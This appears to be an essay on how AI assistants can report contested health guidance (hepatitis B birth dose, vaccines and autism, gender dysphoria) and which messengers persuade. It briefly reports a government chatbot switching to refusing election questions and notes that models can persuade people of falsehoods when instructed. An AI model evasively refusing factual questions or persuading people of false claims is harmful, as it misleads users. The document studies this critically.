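Since the changes of 2025 and 2026, a parent may not be able to learn from a CDC citation what scientists have found or what will happen at the clinic. For years, citing the official source was a sensible rule for an assistant because the CDC summarised the research and most doctors, schools and insurers followed its advice. Now even the federal position is hard to state, since a court suspended the CDC's January schedule and the president then issued his own list.

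A citation can also go out of date without the science changing. An assistant trained mostly on older text may write that, according to the CDC, vaccines do not cause autism. The claim about vaccines would be correct, but the CDC no longer makes it, and a suspicious parent who followed the link would find the agency disputing it. In KFF's 2023 tests, ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC and FDA only when the question was about COVID-19 or vaccines. For most other health claims, it told people to consult trusted sources without naming any. It therefore relied on federal agencies most on the topics where their advice has since changed most.

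The federal government's own chatbot, America.gov, follows the old rule strictly. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026 and promised answers drawn only from official government sources. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and from Grok. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, put 37 questions to it about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder found that it got some right and some wrong, and pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. A system restricted to those agencies has no outside evidence to correct them. Even an accurate summary of the CDC's rewritten autism page would mislead the reader about autism.

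Government sources do not always favour the government, however. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that on its first day the US government's chatbot, America.gov, generally gave evidence-based answers, even when official records contradicted Trump. AFP's report, published in The Straits Times as *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), describes how the chatbot was asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election. It first answered that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. A day later it replied to the same question that it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever, citing official price statistics.

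AFP could not establish whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers while others got refusals. The difference could come from a change still spreading through the system or from ordinary variation between replies. An operator who limits an assistant to one set of sources can change its answers by editing those sources or by declaring a subject off limits, and users may not be able to tell which has happened. The election answers also show that refusing is a poor way to stay out of a dispute, and a parent who gets no answer about a vaccine still has to decide whether to vaccinate the child.

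### Separating four things in an answer

One citation used to cover several different kinds of claim. When official bodies disagree, an assistant can state them separately:

- **What the studies show.** This includes the size of an effect and how certain it is, with the studies or reviews named so that the reader can check them.
- **What each body recommends.** These are facts about institutions, and they need dates. An assistant should look them up, because its training data may be a year old.
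- **Why the recommendations differ.** The bodies may have read different evidence, serve different populations or accept different levels of risk. One of them may also have skipped its usual review.
- **What depends on the family's own values.** Two families can agree on all the facts and still choose differently.

Separating a health body's position from the evidence lets an assistant report the position without endorsing it. For example, an assistant can accurately say that the CDC no longer accepts that vaccines do not cause autism, and also cite the studies that show why the CDC is wrong. Readers who distrust a particular body can then reject its advice and still have the evidence.

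Explaining a disagreement makes an answer longer, and users often want a quick one, so the assistant should begin with the conclusion and keep the rest short. The assistant also has to judge the evidence itself, which it could once leave to the CDC, and assistants still get details and references wrong. Relying on several independent systematic reviews reduces the risk of error. When explaining why health bodies differ, an assistant should keep to the reasons they have given and to facts about their procedures, because it cannot know an official's motives.

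### An example: hepatitis B vaccination at birth

Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver, and a mother can pass it to her baby during birth. About 90% of babies infected that way develop a lifelong infection, which can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer. From 1991 the CDC recommended the vaccine for all infants, and it later specified a first dose within 24 hours of birth. In December 2025 its advisory committee voted to leave the decision to parents and their doctor when the mother has tested negative, and suggested that parents who delay the first dose wait at least two months. The CDC accepted the advice that month. The court later suspended the appointments of the members who had voted, so the status of that advice is also in dispute.

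The best evidence for the birth dose concerns babies whose mothers have hepatitis B. *Effect of hepatitis B immunisation in newborn infants of mothers positive for hepatitis B surface antigen* (Lee et al., 2006) pooled randomised trials and found that vaccination soon after birth cut the risk of infection by about 72%. Adding an injection of antibodies cut it further. For a baby whose mother has tested negative, the benefit is much smaller and harder to measure. The early dose protects that baby if the test was wrong, the mother caught the virus after the test, or someone in the household carries it. Acute hepatitis B among American children fell by about 99% after 1990, but doctors were also testing more pregnant women, so the birth dose doesn't account for the whole decline.

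The vaccine often causes soreness and sometimes fever, and roughly one dose in a million causes a severe allergic reaction. Kennedy has claimed that researchers studied it only briefly. Voices for Vaccines, a pro-vaccine group, replies in *Media Monitor* (2026) that the four or five days of monitoring mentioned in the package inserts covered short-term reactions, and that the same inserts describe follow-up of nine to 18 months. Both sides are describing the same documents, so an assistant can report the two periods and what each was for.

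Health bodies agree about infected mothers and differ about the rest:

| Body | Mother has hepatitis B | Mother has tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| AAP | Vaccine at birth, with antibodies | Vaccine within 24 hours |
| World Health Organization | Vaccine within 24 hours | Vaccine within 24 hours |
| CDC's advisers, December 2025 | Vaccine at birth, with antibodies | Parents and doctor decide; if they wait, first dose at two months or later |
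| United Kingdom | Vaccine at birth | First dose at eight weeks |
| Denmark | Vaccine at birth | No routine vaccination |

Much of the difference comes from how well each country finds mothers with hepatitis B. Denmark and Britain test nearly all pregnant women and can follow up with those who are infected. In the United States, more than one pregnant woman in ten goes untested, and families often change doctors or insurers, so the AAP wants a dose that works even when testing fails. The CDC's advisers gave more weight to parental choice and to what they saw as gaps in the safety research. The US government had planned to help fund a trial of the newborn dose in Guinea-Bissau, but Viral Truths links to a report from October 2026 in which that country's health minister denied approving it. Hepatitis B is far more common there, so American parents could have learned little from the results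 about their own baby's risk.

Values still matter once a parent knows all this, but only in some cases. Parents whose test was negative may reasonably differ over whether a small protection is worth an injection on the first day of life. If the mother has the virus, every body in the table recommends vaccinating at birth, and an assistant that called this a personal choice would be misleading her. An answer to an American parent could be quite short:

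> Health authorities agree that if you have hepatitis B, or haven't been tested, your baby should have the vaccine within 12 hours of birth. If you tested negative, the risk to your baby is low and official advice differs. The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommends a dose within 24 hours, in case the test was wrong or someone at home has the virus. In December 2025 the CDC's advisers left the choice to parents and doctors, though a court has since suspended those advisers' appointments. Serious reactions to the vaccine are very rare, so the early dose is the safer option. If you would rather wait, it's worth checking that nobody who lives with the baby is infected and booking the two-month appointment now.

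The answer makes a recommendation, which some readers will dislike. It also gives them the most important fact, the mother's test result, before naming any institution.

### Settled evidence: vaccines and autism

Official bodies disagree about what the studies of vaccines and autism show, and one side is wrong. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019), the largest study of the MMR vaccine, followed 657,461 children born in Denmark. Vaccinated children were 7% less likely to be diagnosed with autism than unvaccinated children, with a margin of error from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so even at the unfavourable end of that range, the vaccine would account for about two extra cases per 10,000 children.

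No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can show that any effect must be too small to explain much, and they have done so many times for MMR. This answers the CDC's argument that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. The rewritten CDC page focuses on vaccines that babies receive before MMR. There is less research on these, but the evidence is still against a link. *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson et al., 2025), a study of 1.2 million Danish children, found no more autism among those who had received more aluminium from early vaccines. A World Health Organization review the same year also concluded that vaccines do not cause autism.

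The government's stated reasons do not change this. In *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (August 2026) found false and misleading claims in what Kennedy had told CNN about autism and vaccination. Trump publicly blamed vaccines for autism, although the August executive order does not mention autism directly. Seitz and Armour report that the White House did not answer when asked what research the president was relying on.

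An assistant should answer plainly that vaccines do not cause autism and say how large the studies were. It should also mention the CDC's page when the user brings it up or is likely to have seen it. Otherwise, a parent who has read the page may think the assistant is uninformed or hiding something. One sentence is enough to explain that the CDC changed its wording in November 2025, on Kennedy's instructions, and has not produced new evidence of a link.

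### Weak evidence: gender dysphoria in minors

Gender dysphoria is distress felt when a person's sex does not match their sense of being male or female. Some adolescents with it have received puberty blockers, which are drugs that pause puberty, or the hormones testosterone or oestrogen. Health bodies disagree about these treatments too, but the research here leaves much more room for disagreement.

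NHS England commissioned the Cass Review, which reported in 2024 and rested on systematic reviews by the University of York. The York team found 50 studies of puberty blockers in adolescents and rated one high quality, 25 moderate and 24 low. Of 53 studies of hormones, it rated one high, 33 moderate and 19 low. The reviewers used both the high-quality and moderate studies, although some critics claimed that they had thrown out all but two. The reviewers could not draw a firm conclusion about whether blockers improve mental health. For hormones, they found some evidence of psychological improvement over about a year, mostly from studies without a good comparison group.

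Health bodies that agree the evidence is weak have drawn different conclusions from it. England stopped prescribing puberty blockers routinely and advised extreme caution with hormones before 18. Sweden's health board decided in 2022 that the risks probably outweighed the benefits for most minors. A 2025 HHS review also found very little certainty about benefits and favoured psychotherapy. The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline graded much of the same kind of evidence as low quality but supported treatment for adolescents who meet its criteria. The AAP reaffirmed its support in 2023 while commissioning a new review. In 2025 medical societies from Germany, Austria and Switzerland endorsed treatment after careful individual assessment. Professional bodies also disagree with one another. In February 2026 the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised delaying gender-related surgery until age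 19.

The health bodies differ mainly over what to do while the evidence is poor. Cautious bodies emphasise possible harm to fertility and bone density, and the chance that an adolescent will later regret treatment. Bodies that support treatment emphasise the distress of going through an unwanted puberty, whose effects are also hard to reverse, and the experience of clinicians who treat these patients. Low certainty means the true effect could be quite different from the estimate, so an assistant would be equally wrong to say that the treatment has no benefit or that its benefits are proven.

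A good answer would give the state of the evidence, the main positions with their dates, and the considerations that families weigh differently. It would tell an American user about the positions of several European countries as well as the major medical associations' support for treatment. It would also mention the law, since about half of US states prohibit these treatments for minors.

An assistant has to check each claim separately. If it decided that HHS has been unreliable since 2025 and discounted whatever the department publishes, it would get the right result on autism, where HHS departs from the research, but the wrong one on puberty blockers. On that subject, HHS's assessment of how certain the evidence is broadly matches the York team's, whatever one thinks of the department's recommendations.

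### When listing both sides informs, and when it misleads

False balance means presenting two positions as if they had similar support when the evidence strongly favours one. Coverage of the supposed link between vaccines and autism is a standard example. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013), students who read a news article presenting both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than students who read only that there was no link.

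Telling readers what most experts think may not offset the effect of presenting both sides. In an experiment by Koehler (*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, 2016), people saw how many economists on a panel agreed with various statements. Some also read one comment from each side. The comments made readers worse at telling the statements that nearly all the experts accepted from those that split the panel, even though they had also seen the numbers. An assistant that gives one paragraph to the WHO and one to the CDC's autism page may also make scientists seem more divided than they are, even if it adds that most of them side with the WHO.

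A better approach is to tell readers which side the evidence supports and why. Clarke, Dixon and colleagues tested a version of this in *Including "Evidentiary Balance" in News Media Coverage of Vaccine Risk* (2015). Their results suggest that when an article reports both sides but makes clear that science supports only one, readers are less likely to see scientists as divided, and so are more confident that vaccines are safe. These experiments used news articles, and readers may react differently to an assistant they can question.

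Whether to present both sides depends on what the bodies disagree about. If they accept roughly the same findings but recommend different things, as with hepatitis B vaccination for a baby whose mother tested negative or treatment for gender dysphoria, the user needs to hear both recommendations and the reasons for them. If one body disputes a finding that large studies have repeatedly confirmed, the assistant should state the finding and mention that the body disputes it, without presenting the dispute as a reason to doubt the finding. Counting organisations is unreliable, because 210 medical groups may all rely on the same few studies, and a single national review may have examined the evidence more thoroughly than any of them.

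Many questions contain both kinds of disagreement. A parent may ask whether to delay the MMR vaccine because they worry about autism and because the president has recommended separate shots. The assistant has no reason to present two sides on autism. It can report the president's recommendation on separate shots and the doctors' objections, then explain that a delay would leave the child unprotected against measles while the parent waits for a product that may not be on sale.

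## Do trusted messengers change minds, and whose?

If a reader distrusts the CDC, an assistant could quote a trusted messenger, meaning a person or body whose endorsement matters to a group that distrusts other sources. Governments have tried this on a large scale, as when the US government recruited religious leaders in spring 2021 to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. Most experiments on messengers date from that pandemic, and the Republican messenger was usually Donald Trump, so the results may not apply to other diseases or other politicians.

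### Why the messenger might matter

Few people can check for themselves whether a vaccine is safe, so many judge claims about its safety by who makes them. Political scientists call a signal that a party or its leaders support something a "party cue," and they explain its influence in two ways. People may adopt their party's position because the party is part of who they are, or they may treat a leader's opinion as evidence because the leader's views usually match their own. Either way, a leader's endorsement should draw supporters toward a position and may push opponents away from it.

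A messenger may also gain influence by taking an unexpected position. By 2021 many people associated Republicans with doubts about COVID-19 vaccines, so a Republican leader's recommendation to get vaccinated might have made them stop and think. Psychologists call such a message counter-stereotypical.

### Endorsements from a party's own leaders

*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) showed 1,480 Republicans either Trump endorsing COVID-19 vaccination, Biden endorsing it, or a neutral message. Among those not yet vaccinated, intentions to get the vaccine were 7.0% higher after Trump's endorsement than after Biden's, and 5.7% higher than after the neutral message. Most of the gap therefore came from Trump's endorsement raising intentions rather than Biden's lowering them. But Republicans who saw Biden's endorsement were less willing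 to encourage others to get vaccinated.

In March 2021, Wallace and Wegener asked unvaccinated people to imagine a message in favour of the vaccine, and analysed 500 responses (*A test of vaccine endorsement by political in- versus out-group sources*, 2023). Republicans rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated about one point higher on a nine-point scale when the message came from Trump than when it came from Barack Obama, while Democrats rated theirs about one point lower. Obama's endorsement had much the same effect as a message with no named source, so the split came from Trump's endorsement, which raised intentions among Republicans and lowered them among Democrats.

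Wallace and Wegener also asked people what they thought of each speaker. The best explanation for the difference in intentions was how much people liked the speaker and, among Republicans, how biased the speaker seemed. Perceived expertise and honesty explained little once the researchers accounted for liking and bias. This kind of analysis cannot prove causation, but the result fits the view that perceived bias is a separate part of credibility.

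*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) found that Trump voters were less likely to say they would refuse vaccination after hearing from Trump than after hearing from an expert. The idea came from a focus group in which Republicans welcomed five facts from Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, and insisted that no politician, including Trump, would persuade them. Robertson and colleagues showed 387 Trump voters either a recording of Frieden's facts, a Fox News interview in which Trump recommended the vaccine, or no video. The share who said they would not get vaccinated was 35% with no video, 34% after Frieden and 24% after Trump. People in a focus group evidently cannot always predict what will persuade them.

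The result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who had already had one dose. Trump and Frieden also said different things. Trump claimed credit for the vaccine and acknowledged people's freedom to refuse it, and either point might have appealed to his voters even if someone else had made it.

Those three experiments measured intentions, but *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) measured vaccinations. In October 2021, the researchers spent almost $100,000 on YouTube advertisements, mostly clips of Trump's endorsement, in 1,014 randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates. They estimated that the advertisements led to 103 extra first doses in the average county, or about one for each dollar spent.

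That estimate is very uncertain. The one-tailed p-value was 0.097, so if the advertisement had no effect, an increase at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The 95% range runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. The researchers had no non-political advertisement for comparison, so they could not tell whether any well-made advertisement would have worked as well as one featuring Trump.

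The effect was also larger in counties where Trump had won less than 69% of the vote than in his strongest counties, although one might expect the opposite from loyalty to Trump. Larsen and colleagues think opposition to vaccines may have been too strong to overcome in the most conservative places, and point out that crowds at Trump's events booed when he endorsed the vaccine.

### What the same endorsement does to everyone else

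*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 experiments with 85,191 Americans of all parties, so it can show how a Republican endorsement affects Democrats, which a study of Republicans alone cannot. In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, the researchers described a vaccine to about 15,000 people and varied only the line saying who had endorsed it. The table, from the *Online Appendix for Endorsements vs. Information* (2025), gives the change in the percentage likely to get the vaccine, compared with people who saw no endorser.

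| Endorser | Strong Democrats | Independents | Strong Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | −27.2 | −1.3 | +14.7 | −9.2 |
| Anthony Fauci | +6.9 | +9.7 | +0.8 | +5.5 |
| Trump and Fauci | −10.3 | +3.9 | +4.8 | −3.5 |
| Own doctor | −3.8 | +5.5 | +0.3 | +2.4 |
| Pharmacy | +0.8 | +7.8 | +6.3 | +3.9 |
| Health insurer | +3.7 | +3.9 | +6.4 | +3.3 |
| Religious leader | −13.4 | −0.4 | +7.1 | −4.7 |

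The margin of error is about 5 points for the full sample and roughly 8 to 12 points for each party group, so many of these figures could be due to chance. Trump's effects on strong Democrats and strong Republicans are too large to be explained that way. An answer that quoted Trump to equal numbers of each would have made nearly two people unwilling for every one it made willing. Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, was the only endorser who clearly raised intentions overall.

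Even Fauci's advantage had disappeared by April 2021, when Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. None of the eight endorsements they tested raised intentions to get vaccinated overall. Obama's lowered them by 10.9 points and Biden's by 9.7, with no clear difference between the parties. The researchers had not expected this reaction from Democrats, and suggest that those still unvaccinated may have had weak ties to the party or may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

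### Why the endorsement studies differ

| Study | Date | People | Trump compared with | Effect of Trump's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter-King and colleagues | October 2020 | All adults | No endorser | Strong Republicans +14.7 points, strong Democrats −27.2 |
| Wallace and Wegener | March 2021 | Unvaccinated Democrats and Republicans | Obama | Republicans about +1 on a nine-point scale, Democrats about −1 |
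| Pink and colleagues | 2021 | Unvaccinated Republicans | Neutral message | +5.7% |
| Robertson and colleagues | March 2021 | Trump voters not fully vaccinated | No video | Refusals 24%, against 35% |
| Baxter-King and colleagues | March–April 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | No endorser | Strong Republicans −1.6 points, strong Democrats −16.7 |
| Larsen and colleagues | October 2021 | Counties with low vaccination rates | No advertisement | +103 vaccinations per county |

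The results conflict less than their headlines suggest. In October 2020, Baxter-King and colleagues also found that Trump persuaded strong Republicans. Their conclusion was more pessimistic mainly because they counted Democrats too. Larsen and colleagues had good reason to leave Democrats out, because 91% of them had already had the vaccine. An assistant has users from every party, so it has to consider the effect on all of them.

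The spring 2021 results for Republicans seem to conflict, but the margin of error for strong Republicans in the April experiment was about 14 points, so that experiment could easily have missed a gain as large as the one Pink and colleagues found. The endorsements also differed. People in the April experiment read a single line, while people in Pink and colleagues' study saw a real message from Trump.

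When a study was run affects its results, because people who were easy to persuade got vaccinated and dropped out of later samples. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reports only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives in April 2021. It notes that earlier experiments with better results had asked about a hypothetical vaccine in summer 2020, before attitudes hardened.

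Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. Only Larsen and colleagues tested whether Trump's endorsement led to more vaccinations, and their estimate is too imprecise to show whether it did. Together, the experiments make it likely that Trump could persuade some Republicans in 2020 and 2021, but that his endorsement also made Democrats considerably less willing to get vaccinated. It is unclear whether other Republican politicians could have persuaded Republicans too.

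### Information and parallel persuasion

Baxter-King and colleagues had more success with messages that involved no politicians. In June 2021 they asked people about mask rules. Half the respondents saw the words "Following CDC recommendations" added to the option that only unvaccinated people needed masks indoors. The added words raised support for that option by 6 points, from 24%, and the effect was almost identical across parties. In September, when the CDC wanted everyone to wear masks, mentioning the agency raised support for universal masking by 1.5 points, again with no difference by party.

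Information about the vaccines themselves sometimes worked better. In autumn 2022, some people read that doctors and researchers expected another winter surge and that, according to the CDC, vaccines and boosters were the best protection. This raised the share likely to get the latest booster by 8.3 points among vaccinated adults who had not had it, and the share likely to get their children a booster by 16.2 points among parents of vaccinated children. Similar information did not clearly persuade parents of unvaccinated children. In 2021, telling unvaccinated adults how contagious the Delta variant was had not persuaded them either.

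The mask and booster results are examples of parallel persuasion, because the parties moved together. Baxter-King and colleagues also count cases where a message moved nobody as parallel persuasion, and these make up about half of their guidance and information results. The pattern is therefore good evidence that information rarely drives the parties apart, but weaker evidence that it persuades people.

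In the adult booster experiment, the estimated difference in effect between strong Democrats and strong Republicans was zero, with a margin of error of about 7 points. For children's boosters, the margin was about 20 points, so one party could have responded much more than the other.

Some smaller studies found differences between parties, but in opposite directions, which suggests that information doesn't consistently work better for one party. *Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11* reports that a short safety message raised Republican parents' average intention score from 1.10 to 3.13, while Democratic parents' score barely changed from 2.60. In *Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine*, a scientific message increased Democrats' vaccination intentions in October compared with a partisan one, but had no significant effect on Republicans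 or independents.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) is the newest challenge to parallel persuasion. In its experiment, people read misinformation about an unfamiliar vaccine, and some then read a correction attributed to Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made Democrats and Republicans see the vaccine as more harmful, by similar amounts. The correction reduced that belief only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and this was equally true of both groups.

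This result supports the idea that people listen to their own side, but it does not show that a correction needs a partisan messenger. Every correction came from party leaders, so nobody saw one from a doctor or one with no source. Readers may have ignored the other party's correction because of its source, and might have accepted the same facts from a neutral one. An assistant that never mentions a party may avoid this problem.

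### Doctors

Doctors are the obvious neutral messengers, because people of all parties trust them. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes a September 2025 poll in which respondents of every party were most likely to trust their own doctor or health care provider about vaccines. People trust politicians far less. In the March 2026 poll that Axios (2026) describes, 70% of adults had little or no trust in health information from Kennedy, and distrust of Trump and of both parties in Congress was slightly higher.

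Americans are also more likely to accept advice from a doctors' organisation than from the CDC when the two disagree. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports a November 2025 survey on whose advice people would accept if the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' association, disagreed about a vaccine's safety. Among Republicans, 31% would be more likely to accept the AMA's advice and 13% the CDC's. But 32% of Republicans would accept neither, compared with 8% of Democrats, so citing a different organisation would not reach everyone.

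Doctors may also have the least influence over the people who most need persuading. Larsen and colleagues found that in spring 2021, 39% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice on the COVID-19 vaccine, and 35% in their own doctor's. By late summer, the figures were 40% for Trump and 23% for doctors. Confidence in doctors probably fell partly because Republicans who trusted their doctor were more likely to have been vaccinated by then, and so were no longer in the group.

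In the October 2020 experiment, a doctor's endorsement had little measurable effect on members of any party. Many people probably assumed that their doctor would recommend an approved vaccine, so they would have learned nothing new from the endorsement. Telling people what doctors think should help more if they underestimate doctors' support.

For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that about 90% trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. In March 2021 they showed the survey results to a random half of 2,101 adults and followed both groups for nine months. From July, when every adult could get the vaccine, people who had seen the results were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had it, and the gap lasted until the study ended in November.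 The extra vaccinations came mainly from people who had underestimated doctors' support. The researchers checked vaccination certificates and found no sign that people had exaggerated to please them.

This is better evidence than any of the Trump experiments, because it shows that one accurate fact led to a lasting change in behaviour. But it may not apply everywhere. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, ran two similar experiments in Poland. Their messages raised people's estimates of how many scientists considered the vaccines safe, but had no significant effect on attitudes or intentions, regardless of political ideology.

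Timing may explain the difference. Most Czechs in the study had not yet had a chance to get vaccinated when they saw the figures. The Polish experiments took place in December 2021 and June 2022, when vaccines had been widely available for months and most people who wanted one had already received it. The Polish messages also described the views of scientists, whom some people may find more remote than doctors.

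American results are mixed too. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015), a message about medical agreement improved attitudes toward vaccines and reduced belief that they cause autism, though the sample was small and unrepresentative. In a recording, Frieden told Trump voters that more than 95% of doctors offered the COVID-19 vaccine had taken it. The recording had no measurable effect, but only about 115 people heard it, too few to detect a change of 4 points.

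### Clergy and doctors who share a reader's faith

The evidence for using clergy is weaker. A religious leader's endorsement lowered intentions among strong Democrats in October 2020, and its apparent benefit among strong Republicans could be due to chance. Clergy may not be trusted messengers in other countries either. In a Chilean survey reported in *Factors Influencing the Acceptance of COVID-19 Vaccines*, 64% of respondents did not trust religious leaders, while more than 70% had some or high trust in medical professionals.

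A medical expert can also mention a shared faith. In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) showed 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians a video of Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, answering questions about the vaccines. For half of them, the video and accompanying text also made clear that Collins and many other medical experts are religious.

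On 100-point scales, this raised trust in Collins by 8.4 points and the belief that Collins shared the viewer's values by 14.2 points. Intentions to get vaccinated rose by only 1.5 points, though they rose more among the most religious. Shared values can make an expert more credible, which matters because so few Americans think vaccine scientists share theirs. But most of the extra trust did not turn into willingness to get vaccinated, so measuring only trust would have greatly overstated the benefit.

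### Whom should an assistant name?

An assistant has no party identity, though some users think it does. It still chooses whom to name in its answers, but none of these experiments tested that choice, so what follows is an inference from surveys, advertisements and videos.

Naming an in-party politician carries the greatest risk. The assistant usually doesn't know the user's party, and a wrong guess could do more harm than a right one would do good. Politicians also change their positions. An assistant that quoted Trump's 2021 praise for COVID-19 vaccines without mentioning that he has since blamed vaccines for autism would misrepresent his views. Party leaders can also persuade their supporters of false claims. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment in which Trump's anti-vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccines.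 *Party identification and public attitudes toward raw milk, water fluoridation, and acetaminophen* reports that in September 2025 Trump and Kennedy suggested that acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, might cause autism, and that medical organisations criticised the suggestion as unsupported by the evidence.

An assistant should still mention a politician sometimes. For example, if a user says no Republican leader supported the COVID-19 vaccines, the assistant should correct that by citing Trump's endorsement and its date. It should present the endorsement as a fact about Trump, since a politician's opinion is not evidence that a vaccine is safe.

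Naming an agency may be less divisive than the polls suggest, because people who trust an agency less are not always less persuaded by it. In 2021, Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to the CDC's mask advice, even though Democrats trusted the agency far more. But people may now be more likely to react to the CDC along party lines. In the Harvard poll described by Grabenstein, 80% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats approved of what federal health agencies had done under Trump. An assistant should name the CDC when the agency's position matters to the question, and otherwise has little reason to mention it first.

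Doctors look like better messengers for most readers. If a recent survey of doctors covers the vaccine and country in question, an assistant could give its result instead of writing that "experts agree". It should not use the Czech figure for a different vaccine. It can also name bodies such as the AAP, which most people in both parties trust. But naming them will not help much with a reader who thinks all medical organisations are biased.

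Many people who ask an assistant health questions have no doctor they trust or can't get an appointment, so advice to talk to a doctor doesn't help them. The assistant should answer the question fully before suggesting they talk to someone, and it can suggest a pharmacist or the local health department as well as a doctor.

Citing only the study avoids both party cues and distrust of institutions, and lets a sceptical reader check the evidence. It also asks more of that reader, who may not know whether a study is any good. Nor have the experiments on parallel persuasion shown that facts work equally well with no source attached, because the booster message mentioned doctors, researchers and the CDC. The safest approach is probably to give the finding first, explain briefly how researchers reached it, and then name one or two bodies that agree. An answer about MMR and autism might read:

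> No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers in Denmark followed more than 650,000 children and found that autism was no more common among those who had the vaccine. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the World Health Organization have also concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. If something you have read makes you doubt this, we can look at the evidence for it together.

Researchers could test whether this works by randomly varying one sentence in an otherwise identical answer. The sentence would cite a politician from the reader's own party, a survey of doctors, the CDC, only the study, or no source. They should measure belief in the claim as well as trust in the answer, since Chu and colleagues found that trust can rise much more than intentions do. To measure the difference between the parties to within about 3 points, they would need roughly 6,500 readers for each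 version, half from each party.

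## Can a conversation with an AI correct a mistaken health belief?

In most of the experiments on messengers, everyone in a group saw the same message, but an AI assistant can respond to each person's own reasons for a belief. Researchers call it a debunking dialogue when an AI answers those reasons with evidence. These dialogues lower belief in conspiracy theories by roughly 7 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, and they seem to work on both Democrats and Republicans. The evidence on vaccines is weaker. In the trial with the toughest comparison, parents who talked to a chatbot became no more willing to vaccinate than parents who read official material. The same models can also persuade people of false claims when instructed to.

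### How a debunking dialogue works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, and their belief in conspiracy theories was still lower two months later, according to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025).

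Later experiments follow much the same steps. A person describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explains what led them to it, such as an event, a source or a personal experience. An AI model condenses this into one sentence, which the person rates from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers randomly assign people to talk with the AI about that belief or about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. The AI receives the person's reasons and rating along with its instructions, so its first reply can address what the person wrote. After three rounds of conversation, the person rates the same sentence again.

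Suppose a mother believes that officials are hiding evidence that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because her nephew stopped talking soon after his first dose. She rates her belief at 80. The AI might reply that children get the first dose at about the age when signs of autism start to show, so the signs will often follow the dose by coincidence. If she answers that she doesn't trust the CDC, the AI can point to the large study of the vaccine that Danish researchers carried out with Danish records. She then rates her belief at 67.

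### Which ingredient matters?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why these dialogues work. People might respond to the evidence, defer to a machine that seems neutral, or lower their guard because the conversation is friendly. The fall in belief could also come from how the researchers measured it. They changed one feature at a time and compared each version with a baseline that closely followed the 2024 method. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 participants, and the second used GPT-5.2 with 903. All were American adults who had rated their chosen theory at 50 or higher.

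| Experiment | Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | Nothing; the AI argues against the belief with evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| 1 | Just-the-Facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| 1 | Concise | Told the AI to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| 1 | Overt | Told people the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
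| 1 | Adversarial | Told people they would be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| 1 | Abstracted Summary | Left the person's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| 1 | Belief-First Rating | Asked for the first rating before people set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| 1 | No Facts | Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Baseline | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 |
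| 2 | Single Message | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Control | Replaced the subject with an unrelated one | 203 | 1.4 |

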